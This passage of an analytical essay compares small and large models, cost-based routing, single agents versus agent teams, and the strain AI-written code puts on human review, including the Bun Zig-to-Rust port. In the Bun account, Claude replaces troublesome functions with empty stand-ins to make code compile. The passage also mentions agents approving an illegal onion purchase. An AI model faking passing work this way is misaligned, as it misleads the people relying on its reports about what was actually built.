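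The evidence that small models are good enough has a similar limitation. The 8-billion-parameter model xLAM-2 beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 at calling software tools, but newer general models have long since replaced both of those. Belcak and colleagues also mention a family of very small models that matched 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. A small specialised model can therefore match or beat an old general model and still lose to a new one. That doesn't matter if the task is easy enough, because a task like extracting a date from an e-mail doesn't get harder when large models improve.

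### Objections to small models

One objection is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task, because it understands language and the world better. Belcak and colleagues answer that developers can adapt the small model until it is reliable enough. They also expect well-designed agents to split difficult problems into pieces so simple that broad understanding hardly helps. The second answer assumes that the work divides neatly, which Ngo disputed with his example of writing an essay.

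The other objection is about idle machines. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per request when its servers are always busy. A company with only occasional requests might keep them busy 5 per cent of the time, while a provider of a large model serves thousands of customers and stays busy 60 per cent of the time. The costs per request are then

small model: 0.1 / 0.05 = 2
large model: 1 / 0.6 ≈ 1.7

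and the small model is more expensive. Belcak and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and that "the jury is still out". They hope that better software for sharing servers between models will weaken it.

The same providers also sell cheap general models, which pose a different threat. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by about 80 per cent, three weeks after launching it. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) mentions pressure from cheaper Chinese models whose files anyone can download. OpenAI promoted the new prices for jobs such as analysing documents in bulk and sorting customer messages, the same repetitive jobs that Belcak and colleagues want to give to specialised models. A company can now get much of the saving a small specialised model would offer without training one.

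The paper's claim that companies should use small models for simple work looks strong, but its claim that these models should be specialists is weaker, because a company also has to pay to collect data, test the models, and repeat the process whenever a better small model appears.

### What routing saves

Companies don't have to choose one size for everything. They can route each request to the cheapest model they expect to handle it, as the GPT-5 router did. Take the cost of one call to a large model as the unit, and suppose 80 per cent of tasks go to a small model that costs 0.2 per call. The small model fails on 5 per cent of its tasks, which is 4 tasks in every 100. If somebody notices each failure, the large model does the task again, and the average cost per task is

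0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.40

This is 60 per cent cheaper than sending everything to the large model. If nobody notices the failures and each one costs the company 20 units, the result reverses:

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.16

Most of that total is damage from mistakes. Assuming the large model makes no mistakes, the company would have done better to use it for everything.

It could also add a checker. Suppose the checker costs another 0.2 for each task the small model does and catches half the failures. Checking adds 0.16, redoing the failures it catches adds 0.02, and the failures it misses cost 0.40. This brings the total to 0.94, which is hardly worth the trouble.

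Large models do make mistakes, and this helps routing. What matters is how much more often the small model fails. If nobody notices failures, routing a task to the small model pays when

saving per call > (small model's failure rate − large model's failure rate) × loss per failure

If the large model never fails, routing saves 0.8 but adds an expected loss of 5% × 20 = 1, so it is not worthwhile. If the large model fails on 2% of the same tasks, the extra loss falls to 3% × 20 = 0.6, and routing becomes worthwhile even without checking.

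If a call to the large model costs 10 cents, a loss of 20 units is only $2, about the cost of a few minutes of an employee's time. Many business mistakes cost far more. Routing therefore suits work whose mistakes are obvious, such as writing code that can be tested, much better than work such as summarising a contract, where a missing clause may go unnoticed for years.

### Current prices: GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

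OpenAI's current price list happens to match the example. Companies bill for AI by the token, a short piece of text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* gives these prices per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Reused input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $1 | $50 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |

Sol costs a fifth as much as Astra for new input and for output. OpenAI claims it nearly matches Astra at programming, computer use and professional work. Sol is also a general model, not a specialised one, and OpenAI released it after withholding the more capable GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

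Token prices can mislead because one model may need many more tokens than another to do the same job. According to CloudZero, which sells cost-management software, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch of Astra that pricing tokens made no sense and that buyers should look at the price of a completed task. His argument is correct, though it also suited OpenAI, which was launching an expensive model.

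Sol still costs less per task than Astra, by OpenAI's own figures. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, Sol matched Astra on a programming test for about a fifth of the cost, and came within 2.1 points of it on a computer-use test for about a seventh of the cost. On Terminal-Bench Science, a set of scientific computing tasks, Sol cost $5.47 per task and Astra $23.80.

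Astra solved 68.1 per cent of those scientific tasks, so it cost about $35 for each task it solved. Sol would be cheaper per solved task if it solved more than about 16 per cent. This comparison assumes that someone notices every failure and that failures add no other expense. Sol failed a safety test of computer use 4.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.4 per cent for Astra, and mistakes of that kind are harder to ignore.

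The cost gap between models can be much wider than this. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) used list prices from October 2026 to calculate the cost of running agents that answer questions about data. An average attempt, right or wrong, cost $8.46 with Astra, about 150 times the 5.5 cents it cost with GLM, a Chinese model. Having an orchestrator divide the work among several agents multiplied the cost by between 1.7 and 4.0, depending on the group of models. A company that switched to a model costing a fifth as much, then quadrupled that lower cost by dividing up the work, would save only 20 per cent.

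### Why changing models mid-task can cost more

The column for reused input matters most for agents, because an agent works in many steps and the model has to read everything that has happened so far at each one. Providers charge much less for cached input, which is text the same model has recently read. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) measured programming agents and found that cached input made up about 90 per cent of their tokens. Output was only 2 to 4 per cent of the tokens, but the study calculated that it accounted for about half the cost at the prices of Kimi K3, another Chinese model.

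If Astra and Sol used tokens in the proportions this study found for runs with little reasoning, the same job would cost nearly six times as much on Astra as on Sol. This is more than the headline ratio of five because Sol's cached input costs a tenth as much as Astra's.

But a cache works with only one model. Suppose Astra has accumulated 200,000 tokens of e-mails, fares and notes while working on the Lisbon trip, and the next step needs 2,000 tokens of output. With Astra, rereading the material would cost 20 cents and the output 10 cents, or 30 cents in all. Sol has no cache of the material, so reading it would cost 40 cents and the output 2 cents, or 42 cents in all. Moving this step to the cheaper model would make it 40 per cent more expensive, even before any fee for storing the text.

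If Sol kept the job, its next step would cost about 4 cents, and the move would have paid for itself after two steps. Astra could instead give Sol a 5,000-token summary, which would cost a cent to read but might leave out the client's closing time. So routing whole jobs saves far more than routing individual steps, unless the steps need little background. Belcak and colleagues may therefore be right about extracting a date from a single e-mail but wrong about a late step in a long project.

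Keeping context can also improve results and lower costs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that tests whether AI can learn unfamiliar games. Willison notes that Astra scored 62.7 per cent for $26,000 with the standard test software, but 99.9 per cent for $19,000 with software that used OpenAI's methods for preserving the model's reasoning between requests. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so memory may not account for all of the improvement.

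### Is the price of a completed task falling?

If AI keeps getting cheaper, using small models will save less money. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that the price per token of reaching a fixed level of performance had fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. However, the price per token doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, and newer reasoning models use more because they write long calculations before they answer.

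In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) included those extra tokens by calculating the cost of running whole tests. They used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and tracked the models that offered the best performance for their price. The cost of reaching a given score in science, mathematics or programming fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of running the most capable models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because each new one was bigger or reasoned for longer.

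The first version of Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence*, in August 2026, included a result for the price of a completed task that appeared to disagree with Gundlach and colleagues, who found a fall. Zhu (2026) has since withdrawn that result because the data can't show whether the price rose or fell. In the revised version, two of the three estimates show a rise and one shows a fall, but the margin of error around each includes no change. One reason is that tokens per task were counted only once, in the summer of 2026, and Zhu had to apply that count to all the earlier months. The revised paper therefore doesn't conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding.

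Zhu's firmer result is that the price per token, adjusted for quality, fell by about 40 per cent a year between January 2025 and July 2026. The prices of individual models fell by only about 7 per cent a year, so a company that kept using the same model would have saved very little. Almost all of the quality-adjusted fall came from new models that were better for a similar price.

This gives bounded services an advantage, because a company can test a new model on one limited task and switch quickly if it works. The maker of a unified agent can also switch models, but has to check many more kinds of behaviour first.

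Falling AI prices also weaken the case for routing tasks to small models. If a large-model call costs 10 cents, a small-model call costs 2 cents and an unnoticed mistake costs $2, the small model saves money only if its rate of unnoticed mistakes is less than 4 percentage points above the large model's. If both call prices fall by a factor of five and a mistake still costs $2, that margin shrinks to 0.8 percentage points.

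## Experiments comparing one agent with teams of agents

Other companies and researchers have come closer than OpenAI to a fair test of merging. They give the same job to one agent and to a team of agents, then compare the results.

A single agent keeps everything it has read and done on a job in its context, the text a model can attend to at one time. In a typical team, an orchestrator gives each part of the job to a sub-agent, which sees only its instructions and what it finds itself. The sub-agent does its part, sends back a short report and stops, which makes it a bounded service by Drexler's definition.

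### What a hand-off costs

Suppose every hand-off preserves 98 per cent of what the next step needs. Ten hand-offs in a row then preserve 0.98^10, or about 82 per cent. Checks that restore part of what went missing slow the decline considerably:

| Hand-offs in a row | No checking | Checks restore half of each loss | Checks restore nine-tenths of each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |
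| 10 | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 20 | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 50 | 36% | 61% | 90% |

These figures are for agents working in a chain. When an orchestrator sends out ten parts at once, each part makes two crossings, out and back, and about 96 per cent of it survives. That is enough for a list of companies, where a missing entry does little harm, but a computer program may fail unless all ten parts are right. If 98 per cent is instead the chance that a crossing goes perfectly, all twenty crossings go perfectly about 67 per cent of the time.

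*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) favours checking work by having several agents do each step and accepting the answer most of them give. If three agents are each right 98 per cent of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.9 per cent of the time, and a ten-step job is completed without error about 99 per cent of the time. However, this triples the work, and it achieves little if the agents make the same mistakes, as Claudius and its manager did when both approved the illegal onion purchase.

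Messages use up tokens too. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts each message twice, because one agent has to write it and another has to read it. A chain with *L* hand-offs then costs about

(*L* + 1) × *x* + 2 × *m* × *L*

tokens, where *x* is what each agent spends on its own work and *m* is the length of a message. With ten hand-offs, 2,000 tokens of work per agent and messages of 500 tokens, the team spends 22,000 tokens on the job and another 10,000 on communication.

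There is also a general argument that hand-offs can only lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, take it from a standard theorem. If *C* is everything in a single agent's context and *M* is a message based on it, then

information about the right answer in *C* ≥ information about the right answer in *M*

An agent that has *C* could write the message itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done, so it can't do worse.

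Gwern's proof that an agent can never be worse than a tool has the same form and the same gap, because it compares ideal systems. Real models overlook details in the middle of long contexts and get distracted by irrelevant text, so a sub-agent that reads three relevant pages may beat an agent with 300 pages in its context. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when a single agent's context gets long or noisy.

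### Five designs on six kinds of task

The broadest comparison comes from researchers at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a paper they later extended, tested five designs:

- one agent working alone
- three independent agents, whose answers the system joins together without comparing them
- an orchestrator that directs three sub-agents over several rounds
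- three agents that debate as equals
- a hybrid, in which an orchestrator directs sub-agents that can also message one another

They ran these designs on six sets of tasks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic retired one model before they ran the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of design, model and task set. Every design used the same prompts and tools.

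| Task | Success of one agent | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (orchestrator) | +57% |
| Research on many websites | 31.8% | +9% (debate) | −35% |
| Office work such as e-mail and calendars | 62.9% | +6% (debate) | −11% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% |
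| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3 per cent, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, one sub-agent could read the news about a merger while another read the company's official filings and a third looked at its operations. A single agent did these one after another and ran out of steps before it had looked widely enough.

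Crafting in Minecraft follows a fixed order. A single agent made one kind of wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone to the right place and crafting the wall. A team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's job was necessary, and the others used up the budget with messages.

In the paper, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, against 4.4 times for a team with an orchestrator, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. These figures are estimates of the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63 per cent of tasks and single agents 53 per cent, so the teams' failure rate was 1.2 times as high. Teams with an orchestrator failed almost exactly as often as single agents.

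An orchestrator did help with one problem that hand-offs supposedly make worse, which is failing to use facts already established. This happened in roughly 16 to 25 per cent of cases with single agents, compared with 8 per cent with orchestrated teams. Evidently, an agent with everything in one context may still not use it.

### Paying for more tokens

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes a commercial team of agents in which a lead agent plans the research, several sub-agents search at the same time, and a separate agent matches claims to their sources. Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in the other roles beat a single Opus 4 by 90.2 per cent on the company's internal test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The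 team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one company at a time, and failed.

The team used nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. Single agents used about four times as many as an ordinary chat, and teams used about fifteen times as many. On BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure information that OpenAI also used, the number of tokens explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they let the system use enough tokens on the problem.

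Tran and Kiela removed that advantage by giving one agent and five kinds of team the same allowance of reasoning tokens. The questions required several linked facts, such as finding a person, then that person's birthplace, then something about the town. With only 100 tokens, the teams did better, though the models hardly reasoned at that level. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39 per cent and the best team 38 per cent. With larger allowances, the single agent was also either the best system or statistically level with it.

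*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a similar finding by Xu and colleagues, who found that single agents given the same tools and documents as teams often did as well for much less money.

These results show that teams aren't inherently cleverer, but a buyer may not care about equal budgets. Anthropic's lead agent has a context of 200,000 tokens, and five sub-agents can each fill another. If a single agent can't make good use of more tokens, a team may be the only way to buy a better answer. The team is worth having if

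increase in success rate × value of a success > extra cost

Suppose a single agent costs $1 per attempt and a team costs $3, which is close to the ratio of tokens per success that Kim and colleagues measured. They tried to match the budgets, but this ratio suggests that they didn't match everything. On the financial questions, the best team raised success by 28 percentage points, so it is worth the extra $2 if a right answer is worth more than about $7. An expert would need 15 to 30 minutes per question, so a right answer is probably worth that much. On the office tasks, the gain was only 3.5 percentage points, so a right answer would have to be worth more than about $57.

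Token counts can be compared only when the work is the same. In *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams because the single agents' tasks were more demanding.

### The 45 per cent rule

Kim and colleagues also proposed a rule for choosing a design. A team tends to help where a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time, and to hurt above that. They found the threshold by fitting a formula to all 260 combinations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

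0.040 − 0.236 × (single agent's score)

The score is the number of standard deviations from the average. The expression equals zero at a score of 0.17, which corresponds to about 45 per cent success.

The idea is plausible, because a weak agent leaves more room for improvement, but the threshold is very uncertain. The first number could be anywhere from −0.074 to 0.155, so the threshold could be well below or well above 45 per cent. The second number stops being statistically significant once the analysis accounts for the similarity of results on the same set of tasks. Kim and colleagues call this saturation effect their most robust finding. However, the coefficient they cite as remaining significant in that analysis mainly shows that teams do better on the tasks where single agents do better, as one would expect.

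On the software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted in 15 of 16 cases whether the best team would beat a single agent. But each case had only 20 tasks, so each result had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way.

A test on three newer models also fitted the idea. On the web research tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 45 per cent alone and 48 per cent in its best team. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 36 per cent alone and 50 per cent in a team. But the formula predicted that the hybrid design would be best for all three models, and it wasn't best for any.

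The paper also claims that teams do badly on tasks that require many tools. This result also loses statistical significance in the stricter analysis, and the raw results don't fit the claim very well. Debating teams gained slightly on the office tasks, which had the most tools (sixteen). Anthropic lists work with many complex tools among the strengths of teams.

In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the 45 per cent rule on customer service, having published their plan in advance. A language model played the customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company. The customer dealt with either one agent or a team of three, in which an orchestrator talked to the customer, a second agent worked with the database and a third advised on company policy. Yang and Shi used six models and about 7,950 conversations, and limited how much text each system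 could produce.

The team did worse than the single agent in twelve of the thirteen combinations of model and business that passed the validity checks, and tied in the other. It scored 28 points lower on average across the twelve combinations in the main analysis. In two cases the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a gain from using a team, but the team scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit on text, the team at best matched the single agent while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

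Teams are poorly suited to conversations because the customer reveals facts a few at a time, and the orchestrator has to keep passing them on. This team also had a serious fault, because its orchestrator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools. When the orchestrator ordered a change to a record, the database agent carried out the order exactly as written only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a fix but didn't rerun the experiment on the full set as they had planned, so a well-built team might have lost by much less. The fault is still realistic, since Mona's café in Stockholm ordered eggs for a kitchen without a stove for much the same reason.

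The result depends on the customer, too. The one tie became a 10-point gain for the team when another model played the customer.

### Conflicting decisions in programming

One day before Anthropic described its team of research agents, Cognition, which sells the programming agent Devin, published the opposite advice. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) imagined a team of agents copying the mobile game *Flappy Bird*. One sub-agent builds a background that looks like *Super Mario Bros.*, and another builds a bird that moves wrongly and doesn't match the background. The orchestrator then has to combine the two.

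Sending each sub-agent the original request would prevent the first misunderstanding, but the two might still choose different visual styles. Yan argued that every action involves small unwritten decisions, and agents that can't see one another's work will make conflicting ones. He recommended that developers share the full record of the work with agents, not just messages about it, and by default use one agent that does everything in order. For jobs too long for one context, he suggested using a separate model to condense the history into the important decisions, which he admitted was hard to get right.

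The two companies disagree less than their titles suggest. Anthropic's sub-agents mostly read, and two agents that read different websites can't contradict each other's work. Anthropic itself wrote that most programming had fewer parts that could run in parallel than research did, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating with one another. Its early sub-agents had trouble dividing up even the reading. When vaguely told to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the car industry's 2021 chip shortage while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

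Ten months later, Cognition had teams of agents in its own product. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, describes a narrower arrangement in which several agents contribute ideas but only one writes the code. In one version, a second agent reviews Devin's code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed set of changes, about 58 per cent of which are severe.

The reviewer works best if it knows nothing about how the first agent did the job. Yan says this is because a model makes worse decisions as its context fills up, and because a reviewer without the instructions will question things the writer took for granted. His earlier advice to share everything still applies to an agent that continues the work, but a reviewer may do better without the full record. Cognition, which sells this reviewer, doesn't report how many of the bugs Devin would have found if told to check its own work again, so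 the benefit of a second agent hasn't been measured.

Cognition also lets one Devin manage others on jobs that take days. The managing agents gave overly detailed instructions about code they hadn't read, and assumed their sub-agents had the same information they did. Yan expects a hierarchy of agents to work, but calls free-form networks of agents that negotiate with one another "mostly a distraction".

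### How teams fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Mert Cemri and colleagues identified 14 kinds of such failures in more than 1,600 records of work by agent teams built with seven popular software kits. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), about 42 per cent of the failures came from how people had specified the job, a category that includes agents ignoring their role or repeating steps. Another 37 per cent came from agents misunderstanding or working against one another, and 21 per cent from poor checking of the result.

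Hand-offs and other problems between agents account for just over a third of the failures. A single agent can also misread its instructions or fail to check its answer, so working in a team does not explain all the failures in the other two categories.

Cemri and colleagues thought better models would not be enough to prevent these failures, since a badly organised group of capable people can fail too. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), they tried clearer roles and better orchestration in an early version of the study, and found that these weren't enough either. Their view about better models may already be out of date. Yan credits the improvement at Cognition partly to models that are better calibrated about their own limits and better at summarising their context for others, although Cognition still needed a lot of engineering.

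A company can't predict which failures its own design will have just from knowing the kinds of failure. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies failures in more detail, but only in runs that ended in a wrong answer. Teams that succeeded may have had many of the same misunderstandings and recovered from them.

The studies also disagree on the best team size. Kim and colleagues estimate that with a fixed budget, more than three or four agents leave each one too little capacity to reason, although one of the older Gemini models did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for building web applications at about eight, measured by tokens used per agent. But the total number of tokens, which the customer pays for, kept rising as teams grew.

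### Teams built from different models

Most of these teams are copies of one general model with different instructions. Calling one copy the policy adviser doesn't give it any knowledge of policy that the others lack. Drexler described services that developers train separately for different tasks, which these experiments hardly test.

Kim and colleagues built 13 mixed teams for the web research tasks. In seven of them, an orchestrator using one model directed sub-agents using another. All seven did worse than a team made up entirely of the stronger model, by 12.6 points on average. The other six teams, which debated, did 2 points better on average, mostly because of the stronger model in each. The orchestrated teams always did slightly better when the weaker model directed sub-agents using the stronger one than when the roles were reversed. This is weak evidence that the overseer Ngo worried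 about might not need to be the cleverest component, since the gaps were only 2 to 5 points on 100 questions.

One of these comparisons is also in doubt, because the paper gives two different scores for the team made up only of the stronger Claude model. In one part, the best mixed Claude team's 42 per cent is a point below that team's score. In another, that team scores 32 per cent, which would put the mixed team well ahead.

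The models in those teams were all general ones of different sizes. Cognition has tried something closer to a specialist, with discouraging results. Around 2024, large models were bad at editing files, so many companies had the large model describe a change and a small model, used only for this job, rewrite the file. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous instructions. By mid-2025, according to Yan, a single model more often decided on the edit and made it. The specialised service had largely disappeared because the general model had learned its job and the hand-off was no longer worth the errors it caused.

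Cognition then trained a fast, cheap programming model, SWE-1.5, and let it query the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for advice. Yan reports that SWE-1.5 was too weak to identify when it needed help or to work out what to ask. Its successor did better, but still not well enough. Routing has the same problem when the cheap model has to decide which requests are too hard for it.

Cognition had better results when it ran two strong models, Claude and GPT, together and sent each part of the job, such as debugging or writing tests, to whichever was better at it. Yan says this brought real gains on the hardest jobs, but gives no figures. Of these cases, this one comes closest to Drexler's idea that different systems should do what each is best at, though both models are general.

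A direct test would adapt a separate model to each part of a job, then compare the group with one general model at the same total cost, including training. Belcak and colleagues didn't run that experiment either.

### Which jobs divide well

The Lisbon trip is a poor job for a team because it is short, each step depends on the one before, and a single fact, such as the closing time, affects every step. A company comparing conference hotels in 40 cities would do better with sub-agents, because each can judge its own city's hotels without knowing about the others and report its findings in a few lines. Ngo's essay is more like the trip, because the parts of the essay have to agree with one another.

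On this evidence, reading and checking can be divided well among agents, but decisions that have to fit together are better left to one. The same job can include both kinds of work. The furniture maker could have 20 sub-agents study 20 possible takeover targets, one agent keep the plan and negotiate with the chosen company, and another check the contract with a fresh context.

Better models could favor either single agents or teams. They raise the single agent's score, which by Kim's rule leaves less for a team to add, but they also get better at explaining a job to another agent. Cognition's history so far fits Shah's expectation that structured systems would keep moving on to harder jobs. One model took over file editing, and teams moved on to week-long projects.

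In most of these experiments, the agents in a team all run on the same model, one orchestrator directs them, and no person approves the steps. The model and the control are already unified, and only the context is divided. The experiments therefore don't quite test the choice between Gwern's unified agents and Drexler's bounded services.

Hand-offs are also easier to make reliable within one company. Yan's main remedy is to give the next agent the full record of the work, which is easy when that agent is another copy of the same model on the same servers. A firm that hires an outside legal service for one contract will not want to send it every e-mail and draft behind the deal, so the service has to work from a summary.

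## Software development and AI research: when human review becomes the slowest step

In most of those experiments, nobody approved the agents' actions. Software companies still employ people to check code, and they adopted AI agents earlier than companies in almost any other industry, so they are a good place to see what happens to human approval when agents work much faster than the people checking them.

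### From approving lines to approving finished work

Programmers keep a project's code in a repository and record each small set of changes as a commit. When a job is done, they bundle the commits into a pull request so that colleagues can read the changes and accept them into the main version. Now and then the team packages the main version as a release for users.

Since 2022 AI tools have taken over more and more of this chain. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, sort the tools into three generations:

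| Tool | What it produces | What the programmer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, from June 2022 | The next few lines | Each suggestion |
| Interactive agent, from early 2025 | Changes to several files, which it also tests | The changes, while the agent works |
| Autonomous agent, from May 2025 | A whole pull request | The finished pull request |

A programmer can assign a job to an autonomous agent much as they would to a colleague. The agent starts its own computer in the cloud, finds the relevant code, edits and tests it, and sends back a draft. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) notes that such agents also plan their work by breaking the job into smaller tasks.

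An agent like this chooses its own steps, but it stops when the pull request is ready, so Drexler would count it as a service. People still decide which jobs to assign, whether the result is good enough and when to release it. But they approve code less often than they did with autocomplete, and each approval covers far more of it.

### Was the Bun port one agent or many services?

Jarred Sumner went much further in May 2026. He created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, depends on. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. In Zig, programmers have to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing this kept causing leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes before the program can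 run.

Sumner accepted the Rust version of Bun 11 days after starting, and he thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. At list prices, the AI work would have cost about $165,000. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner works at Anthropic and used an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5, so he has a stake in the story. Some of his account is easy to verify, however. Willison searched the installed Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust source files.

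Sumner and Claude first talked for about three hours to decide how to translate each common pattern in the Zig code, and Claude saved their decisions in a written guide. Other copies of Claude then worked out how long the program needed to keep each piece of data in memory, and recorded that too. Sumner tried the process on 3 files before starting on all 1,448.

He ran about 50 workflows, which are loops that hand out small tasks to copies of Claude. In a typical loop, one copy translated a file or fixed an error, two reviewed the result for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. They saw only the changes, not the first copy's reasoning, an arrangement Cognition also found useful for its own reviewer. At peak, 64 copies worked at once.

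The port added just over a million lines. A person checking 400 lines an hour would need about 2,500 hours to read them, more than a year of full-time work. Sumner instead relied on the AI reviewers and on Bun's existing tests, which make more than a million individual checks. The tests are in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. He read a lot of the code next to the original, mostly to see whether the reviewers were catching discrepancies, and made sure the tests were actually running before he accepted the result.

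He also watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. Early on, copies of Claude kept undoing one another's unsaved work, so he had Claude rewrite the instructions to forbid the commands responsible. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced some of the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins, so he added a rule for the reviewers. Both times he corrected the process and left the code to Claude.

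Whether this was one agent depends on what we count. One model did the translating, reviewing and testing, but it worked through thousands of bounded jobs, each with its own context, and no copy of Claude pursued the whole project or decided what the next stage should be. Sumner did that, choosing the language, deciding to translate everything at once, and insisting on a version that closely matched the original. So the port looks a lot like Drexler's picture of services under human direction, except that one general model supplied all of them.

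It also had the weakness we would expect from dividing up work. One copy of Claude put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, and noted that a later phase would supply the proper number. No later phase did, and users with large projects ran into the limit. This was one of 19 known faults that the port introduced, all since fixed by the team. The new version also fixes 128 bugs that were in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count.

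A port is unusually well suited to this approach because the old program defines the right answer in nearly every case, and Bun already had the tests to check it. A team building something new has no old program to compare against and no existing tests.

### A company that tried to double its output

Most companies don't have a million checks ready and rely more on colleagues reading the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied code review at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told staff to double their productivity within a year, as measured by accepted pull requests per engineer. The company set no limit on how much AI they could use.

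He and colleagues analyzed 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They measured how each developer's output changed after that person started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Directly comparing people who used AI with people who didn't would have been misleading, because early adopters were already much more productive before they started using it.

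The average active developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The main estimate of AI's contribution is smaller, a factor of 1.46. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using the tools, then kept growing with use. The size of the effect is rather uncertain, as other methods give average gains from adoption of between 14 and 42 per cent, and the lowest estimates are hard to distinguish from zero.

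The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People had reviewed 89 per cent of pull requests at the start and reviewed 68 per cent at the end, while the share that AI reviewers checked rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Combining these percentages with the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers:

| For every 100 pull requests in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
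|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

Each reviewer commented on about as many pull requests as before, and most of the additional ones were approved without comment or merged with no human review. The number with no human review rose about ninefold. Late in the period, the company also began letting software approve some changes automatically.

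Costs help explain this. In April 2026 the average developer used $856 of Claude Code, or about $19 per pull request. An hour of a colleague's time costs several times that $19, so review can easily be the most expensive part of a small change. Under the approval rule, the company was right to drop a review if the reviewer was unlikely to catch anything costly.

It is hard to tell whether that was so. He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later had to undo. They also found that, in the two weeks after the company accepted an AI-written pull request, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix to the same repository than a new feature. They warn that these measures miss many defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewing also teaches colleagues how the program works, and skipping it might not cause trouble for years.

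Human review became less thorough and also slowed development. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author. The company was also well placed to benefit from AI because it had generous budgets and many new repositories. In its older repositories, AI raised output by only about 12 per cent, which could be due to chance, compared with 44 per cent in the newer ones.

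A trial by the research organisation METR in early 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source programmers 19 per cent slower. METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but judged the results unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI. METR (2026) thinks AI probably does more for developers' speed now than in early 2025. The refusals show how attached developers have become to the tools, but they don't measure how much the tools increase output.

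### Why so much more code leads to so few releases

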